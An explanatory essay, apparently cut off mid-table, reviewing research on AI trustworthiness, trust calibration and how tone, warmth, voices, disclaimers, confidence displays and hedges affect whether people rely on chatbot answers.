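# Whether AI trustworthiness can be built in through training and design rather than presentation cues

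## What does it mean for an AI system to be trustworthy?

An AI system is trustworthy if its properties justify relying on it. Users seldom see those properties directly, and they judge a chatbot's answer partly by how it sounds. Researchers therefore work on two separate problems: how to make AI systems' answers more reliable, and how the presentation of an answer affects readers.

How trustworthy an AI system sounds can differ greatly from how trustworthy it is, as medical advice shows. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge fifteen chatbot answers about common health problems. One answer told a user with a headache and disturbed vision, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." The researchers classed this as inaccurate, based on their own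 reading of standard medical knowledge and without a clinician's check. Without the hedges, the answer would be "It's just eye strain or dehydration. Rest and drink more water." A patient whose headache has a serious cause would stay at home either way, and the system would be just as likely to be wrong about the next headache.

A hedge can still be informative. If a chatbot wrote "probably" mainly when it was wrong, readers would have good reason to heed the word. But nobody can tell from a single answer whether a chatbot does this.

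### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in AI comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever the person's attitude.

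Lee and See took the distinction from a model in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also act on advice from a source they say they trust less. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

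An AI system is trustworthy if it has the properties that justify depending on it, whether or not anyone does. Lee and See sorted the relevant information into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Accuracy is only part of trustworthiness, and Everett and colleagues point out that a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. But reliability is the part that researchers can most easily measure.

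Ordinary users may not distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK fifteen predictions each from a system that classifies skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had great difficulty telling the three apart. A lay person's "I trust it" may therefore mean little more than "I think it's right", which is a reason to interpret trust surveys cautiously. The finding doesn't justify merging the concepts, because all three ratings describe people's impressions rather than the system itself.

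People judge trustworthiness partly from presentation cues, which are surface features they take as signs of reliability, such as tone, a disclaimer, a confidence label or a citation. Lee and See collected early examples from the web, including a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. A formal portrait of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. They also cite work showing that software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to users with dominant personalities, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. These preferences depend on the user's personality and don't indicate whether the advice is good.

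### What counts as appropriate reliance

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See graphed it with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal represents overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it represents distrust, which leads people to leave useful automation unused.

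For single answers, accepting a wrong AI output is usually called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these errors and warns that neither trust scores nor simple counts of agreement with the AI show whether people rely on it appropriately.

Raees and Papangelis, following earlier work, treat the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect, and act on the difference, as central to appropriate reliance. A user can lack this ability and still rely on a system exactly as often as it is right. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a user accepts 70 of its answers at random. On average, the user accepts 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes 58 good decisions. A user who accepted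 every answer would make 70 good decisions, also without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The random user also lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A chatbot might be right 95% of the time about capital cities and 50% of the time about drug doses. Someone who has the same middling trust in it on both subjects may be well calibrated on average, but trusts it too little on capitals and too much on drug doses.

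*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that the automation literature considers trust appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The typical test is to make the system better or worse and see whether people rely on it more or less as a result. Someone who relies on a good system because of its polished manner would fail this test, because they would rely just as much on a bad system with the same manner.

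### Four combinations

Trust and trustworthiness can vary separately, so a system can be trusted, trustworthy, both, or neither. People rightly trust pocket calculators to do arithmetic. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

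Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, provide an example of well-placed distrust. *The Guardian* showed health-related summaries to charities and medical experts. According to Search Engine Journal, a director at Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice that patients should avoid high-fat foods "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Google disputed the reporting, saying that many of the examples relied on incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual. Part of that reply is logically fair, because trustworthiness depends on how a system performs across all its uses, and one bad answer doesn't settle it. But the expert was right to reject this answer, and a newly diagnosed patient might have had no way to tell it was wrong.

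The same four combinations appear among the individual answers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey. The table shows how many of the 115 participants thought each piece of advice was accurate or inaccurate.

| Advice about | Researchers' label | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Accurate | 100 | 11 | 4 |
| A child with high fever | Accurate | 71 | 10 | 34 |
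| Headache with disturbed vision | Inaccurate | 41 | 26 | 48 |
| Heartburn | Inaccurate | 13 | 14 | 88 |

The answers differed in too many ways for anyone to say why the headache advice fooled three times as many people as the heartburn advice. But a change of presentation that made all of these answers more believable would win over some of the 34 people who doubted sound advice about a feverish child, and also some of the 48 who rightly doubted the headache advice. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers was therefore to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust".

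### How a language model is made

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text, and developers build them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can assign a probability to any continuation of a text. It also learns many facts, because storing the capital of France in its parameters, for example, helps it predict text about France. However, pretraining teaches the model to predict likely text, which is not always true.

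Fine-tuning further adjusts the model on a smaller, selected set of examples, typically questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. This turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers and receives a score for each. The score may come from a person, from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a calculation is correct. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can therefore favour correctness, a pleasing manner or a mixture of the two, depending on what earns a high score.

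During evaluation, developers test the model on questions with known answers or in trial situations, and record the results. Testing does not change the model, but it helps developers decide whether to release it or train it further. Developers can also add other components to the finished model, such as a search engine or a program that checks its output, and the reliability of the whole system then depends on those too.

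Each of these stages handles an answer's content and tone together. The same parameters that produce a drug dose also produce the "definitely" in front of it. Training can link a confident tone to correct answers, but the basic procedure doesn't guarantee this.

Systems that state their confidence as a number can be held to a stricter standard, calibrated confidence, which means that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Answers given at 70% confidence, for example, should be right 70% of the time. To check this, a tester collects many answers, groups them by stated confidence and calculates the share that are correct in each group. Calibrated confidence differs from trust calibration, which describes the model's users rather than its output, and either can exist without the other.

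Calibrated confidence may be of little use on its own. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to believe. To help them choose, a confidence signal also needs discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When a cue carries information

The same requirement applies to a cue as loose as tone, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it exact. Take a model that gets 70% of its answers right. Its tone is assured in 90% of its right answers and in 85% of its wrong ones. The chance that an assured answer is right is then

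P(right | assured) = (0.90 × 0.70) / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.30) = 0.63 / 0.885 ≈ 71%.

The listener knew before hearing the tone that the chance was 70%, so the tone raised it by about one percentage point. If the assured tone instead accompanied only 30% of the wrong answers, the chance would be 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that an answer is right, here 7 to 3, by the ratio of how often the cue accompanies right answers to how often it accompanies wrong ones. In the example with 85%, the ratio is 1.06 and the odds hardly change. In the example with 30%, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 7 to 1. If a developer trained the model to sound assured in every answer, or to hedge in every answer, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the tone would carry no information about whether an answer was right.

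Counting out 1,000 answers shows what this means for someone who has to accept or reject each one.

| Share of wrong answers in an assured tone | Assured and right | Assured and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 630 | 255 | 70 | 45 |
| 30% | 630 | 90 | 70 | 210 |

A user who accepts assured answers and rejects hedged ones makes 840 good decisions out of 1,000 when 30% of the wrong answers sound assured, compared with 700 for a user who accepts everything. When 85% of the wrong answers sound assured, the same policy yields 675, slightly worse than ignoring tone, because 61% of the hedged answers the user rejects are right.

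These totals treat both kinds of error as equally bad, which matters when comparing the weaker model with a more reliable one. Consider a model that is right 90% of the time but whose tone gives no clue to which answers are right. A user who accepts all its answers makes 900 good decisions in 1,000, compared with 840 for a user of the weaker model with the informative tone. But the first user acts on 100 wrong answers, while the second acts on only 90 and rejects 280 answers, 70 of them right. Where wrong advice is dangerous and a doctor is within reach, the weaker model could be the better choice. Lee and See anticipated this kind of trade-off. They distinguished "trustworthy" automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, which helps people trust it to the right degree, and thought that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be preferable because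 its users could understand it.

Users don't know the percentages, so they have to guess how likely an answer given in an assured tone is to be correct. They may base that guess on experience with people, and it may be badly off for a machine. The ratio also depends on how the developer trained the model. This blurs the contrast between building trustworthiness in and presenting it, because a tone that tracks correctness is a presentation cue that has to be built in.

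### Three positions

There are roughly three views on where the effort to make AI trustworthy should go. The first is that reliability has to be built in through training, system design and evaluation, because wording cannot make a wrong answer right. Everett and colleagues similarly hold that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than to be trusted. The second is that reliability must also be communicated, because Lee and See judge completely reliable automation to be unachievable, and people need to know when to depend on a system that sometimes fails. The third is that trust belongs to the people and institutions that make and run these systems and can be held to account for them. Philosophers who deny that anyone can, strictly speaking, trust a machine lend support to this view.

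## How much do tone and conversational style change what people believe?

Some presentation cues, such as the hedge "I'm not sure, but", are statements about how reliable an answer is, while friendliness, fluency, length and a human-sounding voice are not. If a chatbot is equally friendly in its right and wrong answers, its friendliness should not change what a reader believes.

To find out whether tone and conversational style change what people believe, researchers need to vary the tone and style of an answer while keeping its facts the same. They also learn more by recording what people do with the answer than by asking how credible it seemed. Few experiments do both, and their results conflict.

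### A chatty health assistant

For *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with misinformation in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the credibility of the assistant and its information.

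Participants who got the chattier version gave higher ratings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), published by Penn State University, reports the direction of this difference but not its size, and a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. The ratings also measure stated trust. Nobody in the experiment had to choose a treatment, and someone might find the ginger claim slightly less absurd in a friendly tone without considering acting on it.

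Liao and Sundar attribute the result to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A stilted reply makes people wary by reminding them that they are dealing with a machine, but they are less wary of a conversational reply because it keeps the stereotype from coming to mind.

This is plausible, but the experiment supports some of its steps better than others. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned the chatbot's style, so they can say that style affected the ratings. They did not randomly assign people's suspicion of machines, and people who felt less suspicious may have differed in other ways that made them more likely to believe the chatbot. The stereotype also concerns feelings and intuition, and people can trust a calculator's sums while thinking it has neither. Many people assume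 that machines are more objective and accurate than humans, and a chatbot that seems more human could weaken that assumption and make people trust it less.

The experiment also tested ways to restore scepticism. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, could choose whether to click it, or had no button. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked the button, and credibility fell only among people who used it.

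People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so the optional button makes checking look more effective than it is. The compulsory button avoids this problem, because everyone in that group had to click. But clicking also gave people new information about the claim, so its effect is weak evidence about presentation. And because every answer in the experiment was false, any loss of belief counted as an improvement. Liao and Sundar therefore could not show whether checking helps people distinguish good health advice from bad, or whether a chatty manner also makes them believe good advice more.

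### The same answer, with and without warmth

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how much people relied on a chatbot that gave both right and wrong answers. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). The chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and close with an offer to "dive in with you". Participants could search the web or question the chatbot further, and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

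The table shows how the warm style changed the odds of each outcome, where 1 means no change. The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, show the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Odds with warm style, relative to neutral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
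| Agreeing with the chatbot, all questions | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
| Answering correctly, all questions | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 |

Doubling the odds means that someone who would otherwise accept a particular wrong answer half the time would accept it about 67% of the time. An effect that large would matter, but the interval runs from 52%, which is almost no change, to 80%.

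Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row because only that result was statistically significant. But the estimate for right answers is nearly the same, so there is little reason to think that warmth specifically increases agreement with wrong answers. More likely, it made people somewhat more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot suggested. That would lower their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and raise it when the chatbot was right, which fits the lack of any clear change in overall accuracy. The chatbot in this experiment was wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, most of the extra agreement would have been with right answers, but users would have been no better at spotting the wrong ones.

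Other things mattered more than warmth. The odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants were also much less likely to agree when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, although they gave that opinion only after answering. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on personal habit, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

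The same researchers got a different result when the AI was trying to change people's minds. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prewritten arguments in either a warm or a neutral tone. For some participants, it also explained the arguments through analogies to their work or hobbies.

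The neutral assistant without these analogies was the most persuasive. On a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts, warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, as did the analogies alone. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. These features didn't detectably change the participants' decisions. Whichever assistant they had talked to, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Tone therefore noticeably affected a stated attitude but had no clear effect on reliance, although the experiment could have missed a small one. The participants had nothing at stake, and there was no correct answer, so their reliance can't be classed as justified or unjustified.

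It isn't clear why warmth backfired. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent in a discussion of public money, but they tested neither idea. Warmth may also combine traits that have opposite effects. *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) found that people believed information more when they perceived the chatbot as agreeable or conscientious, and less when they perceived it as extraverted. A phrase like "Amazing question!" could easily come across as both agreeable and extraverted.

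Participants in both of Yazan's experiments rated even the neutral chatbot above the midpoint of the warmth scale, so the experiments compared a fairly warm manner with a warmer one. A cold chatbot might have produced a larger difference. The experiments also added warmth to an answer whose content was fixed, whereas training a model to be warm can change the content too.

### Human voices and human names

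Researchers can vary a voice without changing the words of the advice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read descriptions of patients' symptoms and choose among three diagnoses, then hear a scripted AI recommendation and choose again. Every participant heard both an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, and a flat, plainly synthetic one. Participants rated the two voices as markedly different.

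Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted their first choice, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. The voice had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took to decide. These choices measure reliance but not overreliance, because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct.

This is only weak evidence that voice has no effect. Each voice contradicted participants in about 160 cases, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points. The human-like voice also said "ähm", the German equivalent of "um", which listeners may take as a sign of uncertainty. These hesitations might have cancelled out any trust it gained by sounding warm.

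A much larger experiment varied a chatbot's whole persona. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of the same model about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a human name, an informal tone, varying response times and an empathetic manner. The least human-like version had a robot icon and a factual, task-oriented style. Participants then played a game with real incentives in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

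People rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. An equivalence test ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than failing to find one in a small sample.

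The result counts against any simple version of Liao and Sundar's explanation, because making the chatbot seem more human did not make people trust it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found no change in how competent or intelligent people thought it was, which may explain why trust did not rise. But giving points to a chatbot is different from believing its medical advice, and people have little reason to be on their guard in a chat about cooking. The conversations were also open-ended, so their content could vary along with the style.

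The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design raised self-reported trust in AI. In Japan, a version with the human-like appearance but without the added empathy lowered it. Each version had only about 100 people per country, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

### Are people responding to style or to information?

Someone who believes a clear, detailed answer may be persuaded by its facts and arguments, which can be good reasons to believe it. Length is especially hard to separate from content, because a longer answer usually contains more claims.

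In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI is less persuasive when its replies are shorter and slower. Their AI systems argued for positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Normally, the AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply and answered almost at once. When the researchers held it to about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half, as a human writer would, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, which brought it level with champion debaters who had practised against it.

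Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could supply. However, the limits changed both the speed and length of its replies, and a long, instant reply might impress people regardless of its content. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) lends support to the information account with an estimate that the density of information in the AI's messages explained 44% of the variability in how persuasive its different versions were, although this is a correlation.

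Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the competing explanations more directly in *Just the Facts*, an experiment with 2,193 US adults who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Most then talked with an AI that argued against the theory, and rated their belief again. Earlier work had found that such conversations reduce belief by unusually large amounts. To see why, the researchers removed one possible cause at a time.

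The researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate, which should have made it feel less friendly. They instructed the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them, or to keep its replies as short as possible, which roughly halved their length. They also replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The AI stayed about as effective in every case. Its effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. A later analysis of the conversations found that larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

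This is good evidence that information produced most of the change, at least in stated belief. Style may also have contributed, because the researchers chose group sizes that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half the effect, and they could have missed a smaller loss. This limited sensitivity may also help explain why shorter replies did not appear to weaken the effect here but did in Hackenburg's experiment. Another likely reason is that Hackenburg's limit cut replies to about a sixth of their usual length, while Costello and colleagues only halved them, which may have left room for the strongest evidence.

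Relevance also seems to matter. The AI in the conspiracy experiment addressed the reasons people had given for their beliefs. Merely adapting a message to its reader appears to do much less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, personalisation added only 0.43 percentage points to the AI's effect, and in the flood-barrier experiment, analogies to people's jobs and hobbies reduced the AI's effect.

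More explanation can also help people notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether an AI had answered reasoning problems correctly. The researchers had created the wrong answers by changing the conclusion but leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could see the mismatch. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The study measured judgements of correctness rather than ratings of trust, and differences that large would matter in practice. But there were only seven wrong answers, and each length category contained different problems, so the errors in the medium-length answers may simply have been easier to spot.

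Even so, readers can't safely believe whichever answer contains the most information. Earlier research cited in *Personalized to Persuade* indicates that inaccurate claims can be as persuasive as accurate ones, and a reader who can't check a claim may mistake a detailed falsehood for evidence. Clarity is an unreliable guide too. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts* (2025), more than 60% of readers' responses favoured language models' health articles over human experts' for their clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, even though the models' articles scored lower on traditional measures of quality.

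## Do disclaimers, confidence displays and citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Developers add some presentation cues to inform users about reliability. A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to everything a chatbot writes. A confidence display, such as "85% confident", usually applies to one answer, and a citation points to evidence for a claim. These cues often make people more cautious, but that is useful only if people are more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

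### Lower trust and better judgement

A warning can lower people's trust in all of a system's answers, or it can help them reject the wrong answers while keeping the right ones. Suppose a user accepts 90% of a system's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A warning that lowers trust in everything might reduce both rates to 60%. A warning that helps the user tell the answers apart might reduce the rate to 85% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones.

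| Warning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Blunt | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Selective | 68 | 6 | 82 |

Both warnings reduce overreliance. The blunt warning would probably show a larger effect on a trust questionnaire because the user accepts fewer answers overall, but this user makes worse decisions than with no warning.

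Blunt warnings can still be worthwhile when mistakes are costly. Suppose a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a share p of the answers are right, and accepting a wrong answer is c times as bad as rejecting a right one. Rejecting more answers then pays off if

c × (1 − p) > p, or c > p / (1 − p).

Rejecting every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time is better than accepting every answer only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one, or more than 19 times as bad if the system is right 95% of the time.

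The formula also helps interpret experiments, many of which use an AI that is right only half the time. At 50% accuracy, rejecting more answers indiscriminately doesn't change the expected number of good decisions. If a cue improves people's overall accuracy in such an experiment, it must have done more than make them warier.

### General warnings and labels

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thorough warning works better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to five groups. The 116 people in the baseline group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a chatbot's answers. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk of language models, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted conversations,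 on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and filled in a questionnaire.

The cards lowered trust, which averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had read them and 3.13 in the baseline group, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about language models in general. Explaining how the risks arise from the way the models work had no clear additional effect. But the cards did not detectably change people's confidence in deciding when to use a language model for health information (an average of 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without).

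Zhou and colleagues conclude that warnings can correct excessive trust without helping people decide when to rely on AI. They infer that trust was excessive partly because, in the baseline group, people who scored lowest on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted the AI most. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. This is suggestive, but better-informed people's trust may not match the system's reliability either.

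The evidence about decisions is weaker still. It comes from a single question about confidence, and people can be confident in bad decisions. In the baseline group, the least knowledgeable participants were also the most confident, so a good warning might reasonably have made them less confident. Participants never had to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so the results show that they became warier but not whether their judgment improved.

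Participants' comments suggest that many did not know how to act on their new caution. They often resolved to verify important information but rarely mentioned what they would check or how. The cards reduced people's preference for language models over ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a health condition, but not for emotional companionship. It isn't clear that this difference matches the risks, since Zhou and colleagues also cite suicides linked to chatbots.

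Most users give a standing disclaimer far less attention than these participants gave the cards. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) is a small exploratory study in which 52 people, most of them highly educated, gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer influenced them from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers and 3.26 for banners. Placement made no significant difference. But paragraphs with no disclaimer still averaged 3.12, so people's own reports are evidently a poor measure of whether a disclaimer influenced them.

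Todkar argues that disclaimers can backfire because people take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty. Some participants did react this way, but comments from such a small sample can't establish how common the reaction is or whether it raises trust on average. Todkar also concludes that disclaimers did little to reduce trust in AI content, based mainly on ratings that stayed above the middle of the scale, but disclaimers could have lowered the ratings without pushing them below the middle. A standing disclaimer can't help people choose between answers, because it is the same for every answer.

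Other general labels are meant to reassure. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three stories about AI that assists drivers with planning, parking and steering. The choice of word had no detectable effect on how much they blamed the AI, how confident they would feel using it or whether they intended to use it.

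People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that such systems care about our well-being, and slightly more likely to think they would be easy to learn to use. The ease-of-use result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight questions at once. The well-being result may just reflect the description participants read, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Every participant saw one label or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either is more reassuring than no label. It suggests that calling a machine "trustworthy" can make it seem well-meaning without making people more willing to use it.

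### Confidence displays on single answers

A confidence display can be more useful than a general warning because it can differ between right and wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong answers included watering the plant every day and a starting dose of labetalol that was five times too high.

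Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%) indicating high or low confidence. The remaining groups saw icons representing sources, either alone or with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and that of wrong answers at 3.63. The type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust, but this doesn't show that indicators hardly matter. The figure compares average trust across types of indicator, and most of those averages combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions. If an indicator raised trust when it showed high confidence and lowered it equally when it showed low confidence, the average would stay the same and this measure would not detect the effect.

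Warren and colleagues labeled answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. People gave the high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and the low-confidence answers 3.62, so an arbitrary label changed ratings about as much as an answer's actual correctness did. The study also found no evidence that the label had less influence when it was misleading. If the two effects add up, labels that always matched the truth would roughly double the ratings gap between right and wrong answers, to about 0.3 points, while labels that were always mistaken would eliminate it.

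The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. Participants now trusted right answers far more than wrong ones, by 1.9 standard deviations compared with less than 0.1 before, and the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge AI systems by their accuracy, but this is true only once people know whether an answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose is seldom told afterwards whether it was right, so the first ratings are closer to everyday use.

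Trust also fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers err towards showing low confidence. This may reduce disappointment when an answer is wrong. But if a chatbot showed low confidence on nearly every answer, its indicator would become another general disclaimer.

The experiment measured people's impressions of one screenshot. They didn't have to make any decisions, and they couldn't learn from experience whether the indicator was accurate. With repeated use, people might come to rely heavily on an accurate indicator or ignore a poor one, so the effects could be larger or smaller in practice.

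### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether this changes what people do. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third group saw no hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

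The table shows how often people gave the right answer. The figures are estimates from statistical models, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two.

| Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
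| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that they helped people resist more of the wrong answers without giving up right ones. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was just as likely to be right as one without. But participants could look things up. In the group with first-person hedges, they reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges probably helped people separate right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to check.

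First-person hedges may also have made people more alert in general. When people in this group saw a wrong answer without a hedge, they gave the right answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. The hedges improved decisions but barely changed people's stated beliefs about the system's trustworthiness, one of the main measures of trust, although people became less willing to use it. Zhou's warning cards, by contrast, clearly lowered trust but were not shown to improve judgement.

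But when the AI was wrong, hedging recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by having the AI. People without the AI did best overall, although their advantage would have been smaller if the AI had been right more than half the time. Random hedges might also stop working over time, because people who repeatedly checked hedged answers and found them no worse than the rest would have good reason to stop checking.

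### Why the same label means different things to different people

Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this with trivia answers that began with different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
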